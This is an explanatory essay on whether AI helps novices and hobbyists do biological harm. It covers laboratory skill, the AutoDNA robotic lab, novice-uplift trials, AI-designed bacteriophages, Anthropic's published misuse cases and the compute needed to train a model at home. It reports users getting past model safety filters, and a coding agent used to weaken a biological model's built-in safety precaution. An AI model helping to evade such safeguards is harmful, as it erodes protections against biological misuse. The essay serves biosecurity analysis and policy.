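The history of weapons programmes doesn't refute SecureBio, however. The staff at Stepnogorsk could already measure liquids and follow a procedure. They struggled to adapt a process to a new place and work out why it failed, skills that Jia and colleagues also say take months or years to learn. The two sides agree surprisingly closely about expert judgement, but disagree over whether someone could do serious harm without it.

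### Why small mistakes add up

Simple arithmetic helps explain why both sides find their view obvious. If a procedure has *k* steps and a person gets each one right with probability *q*, the chance of completing it without a mistake is *q*^*k*. A beginner who gets each of 20 steps right 90% of the time will complete the procedure only about 12% of the time. If practice raises that 90% to 99%, the chance of completing it rises to about 82%. A few weeks of training could therefore turn someone who usually fails into someone who usually succeeds, much as SecureBio says.

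Noticing mistakes early can also save a beginner more work than better manual skill. If the beginner sees each failure at once and repeats only that step, the 20 steps take about 22 attempts on average. If a failure shows only at the end, the beginner needs about eight complete runs on average, or around 165 steps.

The arithmetic holds only if mistakes happen by chance. A novice who has misunderstood something will make the same mistake every time, and repeating the procedure will not help until somebody with expert judgement works out what is wrong.

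### Which skills would a catastrophe require?

Jia and colleagues write that the simplest path to biological misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills. If they are right, skills that take years to learn are not a barrier to that path. But "misuse" can mean an attack that harms only a few people, which is not a catastrophe. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley believes that no single person can hold all the knowledge a complete weapons programme needs. Both claims could be true, because they concern different outcomes.

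The public evidence doesn't settle the question, because that would require showing in detail which skills are enough for a catastrophe, which would itself be dangerous. SecureBio can't describe the path it is worried about without helping someone follow it, so outsiders have to take part of its argument on trust. Governments may have better evidence that they keep secret. Researchers who publish have to use harmless tasks as substitutes, and a novice's success at those shows only that the basic skills can be learned.

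It is safer to treat a lack of basic skill as a delay. It would stop an impulsive person, but a patient one might get past it in a few months. The need for expert judgement is a much better barrier against novices, though it does less to hold back the many hobbyists who are trained scientists. Their professional skills may not carry over to a different kind of organism, as Aum's virologist found, but controls on materials and their own good intentions probably restrain them more than any lack of know-how.

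### Can a robot replace the hands?

Biologists have long tried to make hands-on skill less necessary. In 2009 the political scientists Gautam Mukunda and Kenneth Oye described synthetic biology, which tries to build living systems from standard parts, as "a sustained, well-funded assault" on the need for tacit knowledge. Marris and colleagues object that people in policy took this promise too literally. At the time, students who used the standard DNA parts often found that the parts didn't work reliably, or that a result from one laboratory could not be repeated in another.

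AutoDNA, a robotic laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, comes much closer. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) first described it as a preprint, and *Nature* published the final version on 4 November 2026. A user types a request in ordinary language. AI agents then search the scientific literature, check which reagents are in stock, plan the experiment and write code for the instruments. Robotic arms and automatic pipettes do the handling. Other agents check the results, and if these are poor, the system proposes a reason and tries again.

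To make this work, the designers gave the agents a short description of each instrument's functions and the command for each one. A machine that heats and cools samples, for example, has one command to set the temperature and another to start. The AI wrote code that ran when it had these descriptions, and only vague outlines of programs when it didn't. In a routine test for particular DNA sequences, the AI identified without being told that the tubes needed their lids on during heating. It also detected that it had left out a step, an error that would have made the machines measure empty wells. The results matched those of people doing the same test by hand.

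The lids are a good example of weak tacit knowledge, which an author might leave out because everybody knows it. The robotic arms also replace much bodily skill. In its longest demonstration, AutoDNA stored a sentence in 78 short strands of DNA and read it back. In the preprint, this took 25 instruments, 9,365 steps and almost seven days, and people only refilled the reagents. The final version used 11,382 hardware operations, according to the Chinese news report *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世* (江庆龄, 2026).

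The strands were only eight letters long, whereas a typical gene has hundreds or thousands. In a separate test, AutoDNA added each letter successfully about 97.7% of the time, as good as the rate human experts had reported. Success rates multiply across letters as they do across steps, so about 83% of eight-letter strands would be complete, but only about 10% of 100-letter strands.

People also did more of the work than the word "autonomous" suggests. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, notes that they built and configured the laboratory, prepared the reagents, dealt with a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The experiments used no living cells or animals, and the study did not test whether a novice could do anything dangerous with the system. Building AutoDNA took the combined knowledge of computer scientists and chemists, although its users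 don't need much knowledge themselves.

Other automated laboratories have also had trouble judging results. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes the A-Lab in California, which reported in 2023 that it had made dozens of new materials within days. Its paper later needed a correction, after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new.

For now, a hobbyist can't put 25 instruments and a set of robotic arms in a garage, but might more easily send requests to somebody else's laboratory. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Che, Thavarajah and colleagues had an OpenAI model design experiments for the automated laboratory of Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company. After more than 36,000 tests in two months, the system had cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%, according to Scientific American's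 *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. This depended on the company being willing to run the model's experiments.

If such services become common, they may hold amateurs back more by refusing requests, as DNA companies can, than by demanding skill. AutoDNA tests its code in a simulation before running it, which catches mistakes but does not detect bad intentions. Turner therefore wants laboratories to screen the proposed experiments themselves and to keep records of who authorised them. Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's makers, agrees that the laboratory would need a dedicated safety plan that requires a person's permission at certain points.

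### Skill in machine learning

Machine learning has craft knowledge too. An experienced person can often tell from how the loss is falling that a training run will end badly, or guess that the problem is in the data. They know which settings to try first and which published tricks rarely work. Beginners waste a lot of time because they lack this knowledge. Some errors are also hard to find because they only make the model slightly worse.

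Working code contains much of the craft, though, because a computer can't fill in missing instructions. Every setting has to be in the program, including those its author chose by habit and wouldn't have thought to mention. A newcomer to the NanoGPT speedrun can start by running the current record, which already includes the best contestants' choices, some of them tricks that never appeared in a paper. The code doesn't show why those choices work or include the many others that failed, so the newcomer can get the same result with much less understanding.

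A trained model is even easier to pass on. The factory at Stepnogorsk had written instructions and samples, but it still needed years and a visit from the designers to make a product that wasn't quite the same as the original. Someone who downloads a model's parameters has an exact copy within hours. The copy may be awkward to set up and may behave slightly differently on another chip, but the user doesn't have to learn how to train it.

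The ideas are also often simple. In *We are in the "gentleman scientist" era of AI research*, Goedecke compares the field to the early days of physics and chemistry, when amateurs could still make discoveries. One of his examples is GRPO, a training method that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. A model tries the same problem several times, and training reinforces the attempts that scored above the group's average and discourages the rest. Goedecke thinks an amateur could have had this idea, although the mathematics in the paper looks forbidding. Versions of it had existed for decades, and the discovery was mostly that it works well on large language models. This fits the description of AI as a wide and shallow field, though it is easier to call the idea simple now that someone has shown it works.

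Failed attempts also take much less time in machine learning than in a laboratory. Goedecke once set out to find the strongest model that a laptop could train in five minutes, and ended up with one of 1.8 million parameters. At that pace, a person could try a hundred versions in a little over eight hours and see a score for each. A beginner learning to put the gene for a glowing protein into harmless bacteria has to wait for the bacteria to grow before seeing whether they glow. If they don't, there may be half a dozen possible reasons. The beginner would learn something from each attempt, but at one every two days, a hundred attempts would take more than six months.

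The advantage shrinks as models get bigger, because nobody repeats the training of a frontier model a hundred times to see what went wrong. Companies that train such models depend on large teams with their own communal knowledge of how to prepare the data and keep thousands of chips working together. A hobbyist who downloads a model gets the result of that knowledge but not the knowledge itself, and would have to acquire both it and the chips to train a rival from scratch.

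## Do AI models help novices in the laboratory?

Developers train language models on a great deal of written biology, so a beginner with no mentor can ask a model why an experiment failed. In 2023, researchers began measuring how much this kind of help is worth. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) traces the worry about such help to a classroom exercise at MIT, in which chatbots gave alarming answers about pandemic pathogens within an hour. Two larger studies followed. OpenAI tested 100 people and found that GPT-4 gave at most a mild advantage over the internet alone, small enough to be due to chance. RAND, a research institute, found no significant difference between attack plans that people wrote with AI and without it. Both studies used models that are now long out of date, and both judged only what people wrote.

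### The Active Site trial

The best evidence from a real laboratory is the trial that Active Site ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the 153 participants, none of whom had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. The organisers divided them at random so that talent and background would be roughly equal in both groups. In one group, 77 people could use the internet and the strongest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked.

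All participants first had safety training and four hours of practice with language models. They then came in for four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks, and the organisers paid them by the hour. The five tasks modelled the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the product. Staff told participants what to achieve but not how. Participants had to choose the supplies they needed from a list that included useless ones, and they could try as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group had produced them.

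The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four people with AI did so, and five without it. The group with AI did better at cell culture (keeping human cells alive and multiplying outside the body), which was one of the three tasks.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three central tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
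| Completed cell culture, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |
| All three tasks, as the organisers had assumed | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| All three tasks, as experts and forecasters had predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |

If AI made no difference to cell culture, a gap at least as large as the one between 68.8% and 55.3% would occur by chance about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold. Among regular attenders the figure was 2.5%, but that comparison leaves out the people who gave up, and making several comparisons raises the chance that one passes by luck. The group with AI also mastered cell culture about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues split the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. AI seems to have helped people get started and get further, though hardly anyone reached the end.

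Participants with and without AI both named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model. A video can show how someone holds a tube or what healthy cells look like. Between the second week and the last, participants with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it became surer that it would have helped. Participants who used the models heavily did no better at cell culture than those who hardly used them.

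The most relevant result on tacit knowledge is that 55% of the novices in the group without AI learned cell culture from the internet in eight weeks. The organisers had expected it to be hard to learn without a mentor. This supports SecureBio's claim that beginners can pick up basic laboratory skills in weeks or months. However, most of this group failed at the full set of tasks, which was much harder than the experts had predicted.

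### Why the trial doesn't show that AI had no effect

Only nine people completed the central tasks, so a small effect of chance could have changed the result. If three more people with AI had finished, that group's success rate would have been 9.1%, and AI would have appeared to raise success by almost 40%. Hong and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62 for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it. This is the range of true values that fits the data reasonably well, so AI could have cut the chance of success to about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

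A trial's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. The organisers had planned for 90% power, but they had assumed that far more people would succeed. At the success rate they saw, the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds, which here means a rise in completion from 6.6% to about 12%. It had about 75% power to detect a tripling.

Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model, so that the results on each task informed the estimates for the others. They estimated that AI made novices 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and a probability of about 85% that AI helped at all. For a novice with a 10% chance of succeeding unaided, that means a 14% chance with AI, with an interval of 7% to 26%. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than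 one planned in advance, but it does make a very large effect, such as a tenfold one, implausible for the AI models of mid-2025.

A hobbyist would face obstacles that the participants didn't. The participants worked in a fully equipped and stocked laboratory, so they never had to set one up or persuade a company to sell them supplies. They did the tasks separately, some in simplified form, rather than carrying one project through from beginning to end. Their AI models also ran without the filters that companies use to block dangerous biology. But a patient hobbyist with friends at a community laboratory would avoid some restrictions that the participants faced. They had to stop after eight weeks, could not ask another person for advice and were not allowed to study at home.

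### Bad advice

The trial alone could not show whether novices failed because text can't teach hands-on skill or because the AI gave them bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports what a team from SecureBio and RAND learned from the participants' conversations with AI and their laboratory notebooks. The team focused on a task in which participants had to make two choices by reasoning alone before starting the hands-on work. An AI model with enough information should have got both right.

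Of the 77 people with AI, 60 got as far as requesting supplies. Many of them requested the right supplies along with wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. The original analysis counted nearly all 60 as having chosen correctly, which made the later failures look like failures of technique. By their last attempt, only 33 had made the first choice correctly, and only 29 had made both correctly. Twelve of those 29 (41%) succeeded, compared with 16% of all 77. The models often gave incorrect advice about the choices.

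If 41% of all 60 had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes on this task, roughly twice the actual number. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because the people who chose well may also have been more careful in their lab work. And 17 of the 29 who chose correctly still failed, so better advice would not have removed the need for skill. The finding supports the case against the tacit-knowledge barrier that SecureBio had published only a month before, but the counts are hard to dispute because they come from notebooks that the participants kept at the time.

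Rodriguez and colleagues write that models from 2026 no longer make these mistakes and cope much better with badly worded questions, so they think a new trial could find more uplift. No laboratory trial with such models seems to have reported results yet. Reflection, an AI company, says in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that its laboratory trials are at an early stage. So far it has only run a small test of marginal risk, in which novices wrote a plan with help from either Beam, its new model, or Kimi K3, which was already available. Beam's users scored lower, but there were too few of them for the difference to be statistically significant, and nobody tested whether any of the plans would work.

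### Novices at a computer

AI helps novices much more when the whole task is done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people problems from eight sets of questions relevant to biosecurity, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the sets also had scores from experts who had used the internet but not AI, and the novices with AI beat those experts on three. About 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting the information they wanted despite the models' safeguards.

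The comparison with experts somewhat favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The study was also small. Ten people without a scientific background did all the written and multiple-choice work, and the other 47 did the programming tasks. Many questions involved picking the correct statements from a list, which someone can do without being able to use the answer. The AI models often scored higher alone than with a novice, so the novices must sometimes have ignored good advice or asked for help in the wrong way.

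Participants in both studies used AI models from about the same period, so better AI doesn't explain why one study found a large effect and the other a small and uncertain one. Chan and colleagues advise against comparing the figures directly, because one is a score on a set of questions and the other measures whether people completed a laboratory task. Even so, a smaller effect in the laboratory makes sense. After getting a correct answer from the AI, a person there still has to carry it out, notice if it goes wrong and describe the problem accurately enough for the AI to help again. Novices may leave out an important detail because they don't know which ones matter.

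AI models also have trouble with the judgement that takes people years to acquire. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects, up to the moment of a decision, and asked them what to do next. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria, which the researchers had based on what the laboratory actually decided. The agents interpreted earlier results well but rarely chose the right next experiment. They did much better with a one-sentence hint, so they seem to have had the knowledge but failed to apply it. Novices are the people least able to supply such a hint. The scores may slightly understate the agents' judgement, because a laboratory's own decision isn't always the best one.

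### Help for people who already know some biology

Someone with training can give the hint and spot a bad answer. Chan and colleagues therefore expect people with basic university biology to gain more from AI than complete novices do. Experts in a neighbouring field could use it to fill gaps in their knowledge, while experts in the field itself would mostly gain speed and help with troubleshooting. This matters for home biology because many hobbyists have degrees. The Active Site trial excluded anyone with much laboratory experience, so it can't show how much AI would help such people. There seems to be no similar published trial with trained biologists.

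There are some signs that AI models would help novices in the laboratory. In the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical laboratory problems, the best model scored 43.8%, while virologists answering questions in their own specialities scored 22.1%. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, SecureBio's Jasper Götting, who worked on the test, thinks people call such knowledge tacit partly because nobody can keep so many scattered facts in mind without years of experience to connect them to. He suggests that AI models can answer these questions because they can retain the facts without that experience. Chan and colleagues also describe CRISPR-GPT, an AI system that helped junior researchers plan gene-editing experiments, which they then carried out successfully.

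Most biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed were more worried about sophisticated people than about novices. The article gives the example of a disgruntled virologist, who with AI would be more likely to succeed than an untrained person who wanted to do harm. Virologists are far less common than novices, but they need much less help.

The United States produces almost 10,000 doctorates in biology and medicine a year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. The deadliest in the country's modern history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. Nearly everyone who could attempt an attack plainly doesn't want to. If skill and the wish to do harm seldom occur in the same person, AI might increase the danger by giving some skill to people who already have the wish. The historical record can't show by how much. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University points out that there have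 been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in all of history, which makes it hard to tell whether a lack of knowledge or something else has kept the number down.

### AI models of proteins and genomes

Besides chatbots, biologists use biological AI models, which are trained on data about proteins or DNA instead of ordinary text. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Evo was trained to predict each letter of a DNA sequence from the ones before it, much as a language model predicts the next token, so it can also generate new sequences. Researchers used another model, ESM3, to design a working fluorescent protein that matched its nearest known relative in only 58% of its sequence.

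Biosecurity researchers used to think chatbots raised the floor by helping novices, and biological models raised the ceiling by helping experts do things nobody could do before. Many biological models are easy to obtain. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools from 76 countries and examined 57 of the best. Of the tools considered potentially dangerous in the survey, 61.5% were fully open source.

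People can have access to a tool without being able to use it. Transformer's reporter, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, looked up a half-remembered protein in AlphaFold's database and understood little of the results. A chatbot could have explained the terms, but the reporter would have found it exhausting to work out what to do with them.

### The AI-designed bacteriophages

In the most discussed achievement of these models so far, King, Driscoll and colleagues used versions of Evo to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria and not people. Their paper, *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, was posted in September 2025 and published in *Science* in August 2026. They used ΦX174, a very small phage that laboratories have studied for decades, as a template. According to Plenty of Room's *Is the age of generative biology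 here?*, the team tested 285 designs, and 16 of them stopped the growth of the bacteria they were meant to infect. None could grow in another common laboratory strain.

People disagree about how new these phages are. The title of the first version included the phrase "novel bacteriophages", but the title in *Science* omits "novel". Plenty of Room notes that the phages clearly resemble their template, ΦX174, though many differ from it enough to count as new species by some standards. The designs closest to the natural phage were the most likely to work. Chan and colleagues cite a later study which found that the model's viable phages were close to known sequences.

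A review on PREreview, a website where scientists comment on early versions of papers, praises the laboratory work but objects that the team did not compare the model with simpler methods. If someone made the same number of changes to ΦX174 by copying variations from its natural relatives, and about as many of the results worked, the AI would have added very little. Without such a comparison, 16 successes out of 285 are hard to interpret.

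What a virus can do matters more for safety than how new its sequence is. To cause a catastrophe, a virus would have to infect people, spread between them and make many of them seriously ill, and these are separate and difficult problems. Chan and colleagues write that no published study has shown AI designing a new human pathogen that then worked in the laboratory. Professional biologists also had to make and test every design in the phage study. But the model is freely available, and other groups can build on it. Doni Bloomfield, a law professor who works on biosecurity, told Scientific American that scientists should be very cautious about extending the method to viruses that infect more complex life.

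### Coding agents between the chatbot and the biological model

The reporter who got lost in AlphaFold's database could now hand much of the task to a coding agent, an AI model that writes and runs programs to complete a long job. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black argue in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, written for the research organisation GovAI, that such agents make the distinction between chatbots and biological models less clear. They describe agents that already run biological models for people who couldn't do it themselves, and they expect agents also to help people modify such models and build new ones.

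In a small case study by Righetti and colleagues, one of the three researchers, an AI engineer with no background in biology, used a coding agent to weaken a safety precaution built into a biological model. The work took one weekend. They published the result because they think it adds little danger today, since better models of the same kind are already public. The engineer's professional skill makes the study a poor test of what a novice could do, but it is a fairer test of what a programmer interested in biology could do, and there are many more programmers than computational biologists.

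Data may limit how far this goes, because an agent can write code but can't supply measurements that nobody has made. Righetti and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold 2 cost about $1 million in computing at 2021 prices and might cost as little as $50,000 today. The model learned from a collection of protein structures that took decades of laboratory work and cost about $12 billion. A hobbyist can use that collection because scientists made it public. If a dangerous ability needed data that no one had published, cheap computing and good agents would not be enough.

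They therefore want tighter controls on access to new data on dangerous viruses, and checks on who uses the most powerful biological models. They also want governments to make DNA screening mandatory, because an agent's user still needs somebody to make the DNA, however well the agent writes code.

### Five cases from Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, which describes five cases of people using its products for work that could support biological weapons. All five cases involved people in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. As far as Anthropic knew, no company had previously published such evidence about its own products.

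Three of the five cases concerned viruses. In the first, a group asked for help with a grant application for research at a military institute. The research could have made chikungunya, a painful disease carried by mosquitoes, more transmissible. Anthropic's safety filter blocked the requests, though the research seems to have continued. In the second, a researcher spent weeks planning work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters on the company's stronger models restricted this person to its weakest ones, which gave mainly clerical help. In the third, Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft an entire grant application on the virus family that includes smallpox. The filter allowed it because the project explicitly aimed to weaken a virus. The other two cases involved venoms and toxins, which can't spread from person to person, and the filter mostly allowed that work too.

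None of these people was a novice or, as far as anyone can tell, a hobbyist. Anthropic says they are working scientists and does not assert that they meant harm. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, quotes the biodefence scholar Gregory Koblentz's warning that no one can tell from the cases whether the research was linked to a weapons programme. All the pathogens involved already make people ill somewhere in the world, so scientists have ordinary reasons to study them. The people in these cases may have hidden their identities because the work was secret, or because they wanted the best tools for their careers.

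The cases support the view that AI is already useful to experts in this field, but they don't show whether it can turn a beginner into an expert. Anthropic chose them as the most notable examples it had found, and may have paid less attention to novices whose requests its filters had blocked.

### Why companies added safeguards without proof

The filters in these cases are classifiers, separate programs that check conversations for dangerous biology and can block an answer. Anthropic put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4 in 2025, partly because novices who used it in the company's tests made better plans for obtaining a biological weapon. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier studies of this kind had as few as eight to ten participants. In December 2025 OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices to cause severe biological harm. Neither company had shown that its models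 made novices more successful in a laboratory, and Active Site's trial, published two months later, didn't show this either.

One reason not to wait for proof is that it arrives late. The Active Site trial ended in August 2025, and its results came out in February 2026, the same month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6. By then, the companies had already replaced the models tested in the trial. Even a faster trial would have to use harmless tasks in place of dangerous ones.

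Another reason for safeguards is the size of the possible harm. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that an unprotected model has a 1% chance of leading to an attack that kills 100,000 people, and that safeguards would halve that chance. They would save 500 lives on average, which would justify a good deal of inconvenience. But this reasoning can justify almost any restriction if someone assumes a large enough disaster. It needs at least a rough estimate of the probability, and trials are one of the few ways to get one.

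Anthropic now adds restrictions when tests fail to show that a model is safe, instead of waiting for evidence of danger as it once would have. The company says its 2025 tests clearly showed that its models could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, so its safeguards at the time were mainly meant to keep novices from recreating known weapons. Because it says it can no longer give that assurance about its recent models, it released Claude Fable 5 "out of an abundance of caution" with filters that restrict a wide range of dual-use biology.

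The change is voluntary. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, praised Anthropic for finding and publishing the cases, but pointed out that no American policy requires companies to test their models for such risks. A competitor that thinks the danger is exaggerated can leave the filters out, and people who download an open-weight model can run it without them.

Stricter filters also refuse more questions from honest users. Anthropic has concluded that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users that check the account and the institution behind it. A university scientist could pass such a check fairly easily, but a hobbyist with no institution would have the same trouble as when ordering DNA.

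## Can someone train dangerous AI on a home computer?

A hobbyist whom AI companies turn away could in principle train their own model without filters. The basic methods are public, and nobody has to approve the project. The main obstacle is computing power.

### What one graphics card can do

A fast gaming card might sustain 10^14 operations a second during training. If it ran day and night for a year (about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds), it would complete roughly 3 × 10^21 operations. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its theoretical top speed. That is about 10^22 in a year, or roughly three times the gaming card's total. Large developers have far more computing power mainly because they have so many chips.

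Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and a common rule of thumb is to use 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, the home card could train a model of about 5 billion parameters in a year, forty times the size of the one in the NanoGPT speedrun. But the usual training method needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 80 gigabytes for this model, and most gaming cards have 32 or less. The hobbyist would need to train a smaller model or settle for a much slower run.

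Stronger models need far more computing. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 operations and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Both open-weight models were somewhat behind the frontier when they came out. Developers rarely publish such figures for their newest models, but Heim and Koessler found that training compute had grown about fourfold a year since 2010. Barnett writes in *The Closing Window* (2026) that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips. The last row of the table is a guess at a run of that size, using 100,000 H100s at about 40% of their top speed. The rental costs are based on the same speed and $3 an hour for each chip.

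| Training run or legal threshold | Operations | One home card | Rented H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10^24 | 950 years | $6 million |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5 × 10^24 | 1,600 years | $10 million |
| European Union threshold | 10^25 | 3,200 years | $21 million |
| American threshold of 2023 | 10^26 | 32,000 years | $210 million |
| 100,000 H100s for 100 days | 3.5 × 10^26 | 110,000 years | $720 million |

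Training at this scale is impractical on a home card but more feasible on rented chips. Few hobbyists have $10 million to spend on renting them, though some rich enthusiasts do. The full cost would be higher, because these figures leave out failed attempts, data and staff. A cloud company would also notice a customer who rented thousands of chips for weeks.

Hobbyists could also pool their graphics cards. About 3,200 cards could perform 10^25 operations in a year, and volunteers have lent far more computers than that to scientific projects. But chips training one model have to keep exchanging their parameter changes, and home internet connections are slow. Researchers are working on methods that need less exchange. Barnett considers these methods among the main ways to train a dangerous model without a large data centre, and notes that both frontier companies and smaller groups keep publishing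 improvements.

### Why the law counts operations

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the government if they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California used the same figure in a law on frontier models later that year.

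A person with one gaming card would need thousands of years to reach either threshold, and the thresholds are partly meant to exclude such people. Heim and Koessler argue that a threshold based on training compute puts the burden on the developers who can best afford it, because computing costs money. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, and a cloud company can check it without seeing the model. More training compute also tends to give lower loss and greater abilities, a regularity that researchers call a scaling law.

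Heim and Koessler call compute an imperfect proxy for risk, so neither threshold marks the point where a model becomes dangerous. They want regulators to use compute only as a first filter and to base further decisions on tests of the model. They accept that some models trained with little compute could pose significant risks. They see more efficient training as a reason to lower the thresholds, because models below them can do more each year. But as computing gets cheaper, smaller developers will start to cross a fixed threshold, and regulators may then want to raise it to spare them.

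### How fast could a home computer catch up?

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes the falling cost of training with a formula. If a developer spends *i* dollars, the model's performance is *p* = *f*_a(*f*_h(*i*)), where *f*_h is the number of operations the money buys and *f*_a is the performance those operations produce. Better hardware increases *f*_h, and better algorithms increase *f*_a. Training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

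This lets more people afford any given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. It also gives everyone better performance for the same money, which they call the performance effect, so a large developer that keeps spending stays ahead. They conclude that dangerous abilities will probably appear first in large developers' models and spread to others later.

The home card would need about 3,200 years for a run of 10^25 operations. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *r* each year, a one-year run on the card will match what 10^25 operations achieve today after ln 3,200 / ln *r* years. Barnett cites estimates of *r* from 3, which gives about seven years, to 60, which gives about two. The cost of matching GPT-2 fell by a factor of about 600 between 2019 and early 2026, or 2.5 a year, partly because hardware got cheaper. At that rate, the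 card would need almost nine years to catch up.

*Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites an older projection that the cost of training a model of a given capability will fall a thousandfold in five years. If that holds, someone could train a model as good as the best of 2024 for the price of a family car in 2029. Companies have sold models of that class to the public for years without a catastrophe, so this prospect is not very frightening. A similar fall in the cost of matching the best models of 2026 would be more worrying, because their developers are less sure that those models are safe.

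The delay gives governments and companies time to learn what a new ability makes possible and prepare for it. They could, for example, use a strong model to find and repair software flaws before attackers can exploit them with weaker models. Pilz and colleagues warn that this may work badly in biotechnology, where attack may be much easier than defence. If an ability is dangerous and nobody finds a defence, a hobbyist's model with that ability would be just as harmful, even if it arrived years after the frontier models.

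### Do gains in small models carry over to large ones?

The estimates of *r* come largely from progress in big models, and small ones may have gained much less. An influential study estimated that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to reproduce this gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training small models with and without the period's main improvements. Together, the improvements they tested made training 7.9 times more efficient, less than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying their separate effects. Even with generous estimates for improvements they could not test, the total gain was less than 100-fold.

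Gundlach and colleagues think most of the missing progress depends on scale. The largest part came from replacing LSTMs, an older kind of model that reads text one token at a time, with Transformers, the design behind today's language models. They trained both kinds at several sizes, none above 29 million parameters. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a better one. A second improvement, a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, also matters more in large runs. Extending these trends to the compute budgets of 2023 gives a 3,360-fold total gain, most of it from these two changes.

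This puts someone with little hardware at a disadvantage. In a run of 10^16 operations, the algorithmic gain over about a decade may have been only twentyfold, less than the gain from better chips. But the home card can do 10^16 operations in under two minutes. In a full year, it can do about a quarter of the 1.3 × 10^22 operations that Gundlach and colleagues use for a large run in 2023. If their trends hold, a hobbyist who trains a model for a year would get much of the benefit from better algorithms, but one who trains a model in an evening would not.

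The largest models in the paper were tiny, so the total depends on a long extrapolation, and a small error in the trend would change it a lot. The paper also includes no experiments on better training data and does not cover methods introduced after 2023. I trust the general finding, that gains depend on scale, more than the figure of 3,360.

The finding also affects what a hobbyist can discover. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an important idea may look modest in a small test, and that some ideas might make small models worse while improving large ones. A hobbyist would probably discard ideas of the second kind. But the Transformer's advantage showed up in models that a home computer can train, and it grew visibly as the models got bigger. An amateur who tests an idea at several model sizes could notice such a pattern, and a company could then try the idea at full scale, as companies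 did with Muon, the speedrun's optimizer.

### AI agents that experiment on one card

An AI agent can now do much of this testing. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, in which an agent edits the code for training a small language model, trains the model for five minutes and keeps the change if the score improves. The agent runs about a hundred experiments overnight. adlrocha's *Auto-research* describes a 10.5-hour session on one H100 that improved the score by 2.82%. At $3 an hour, the session would cost about $32.

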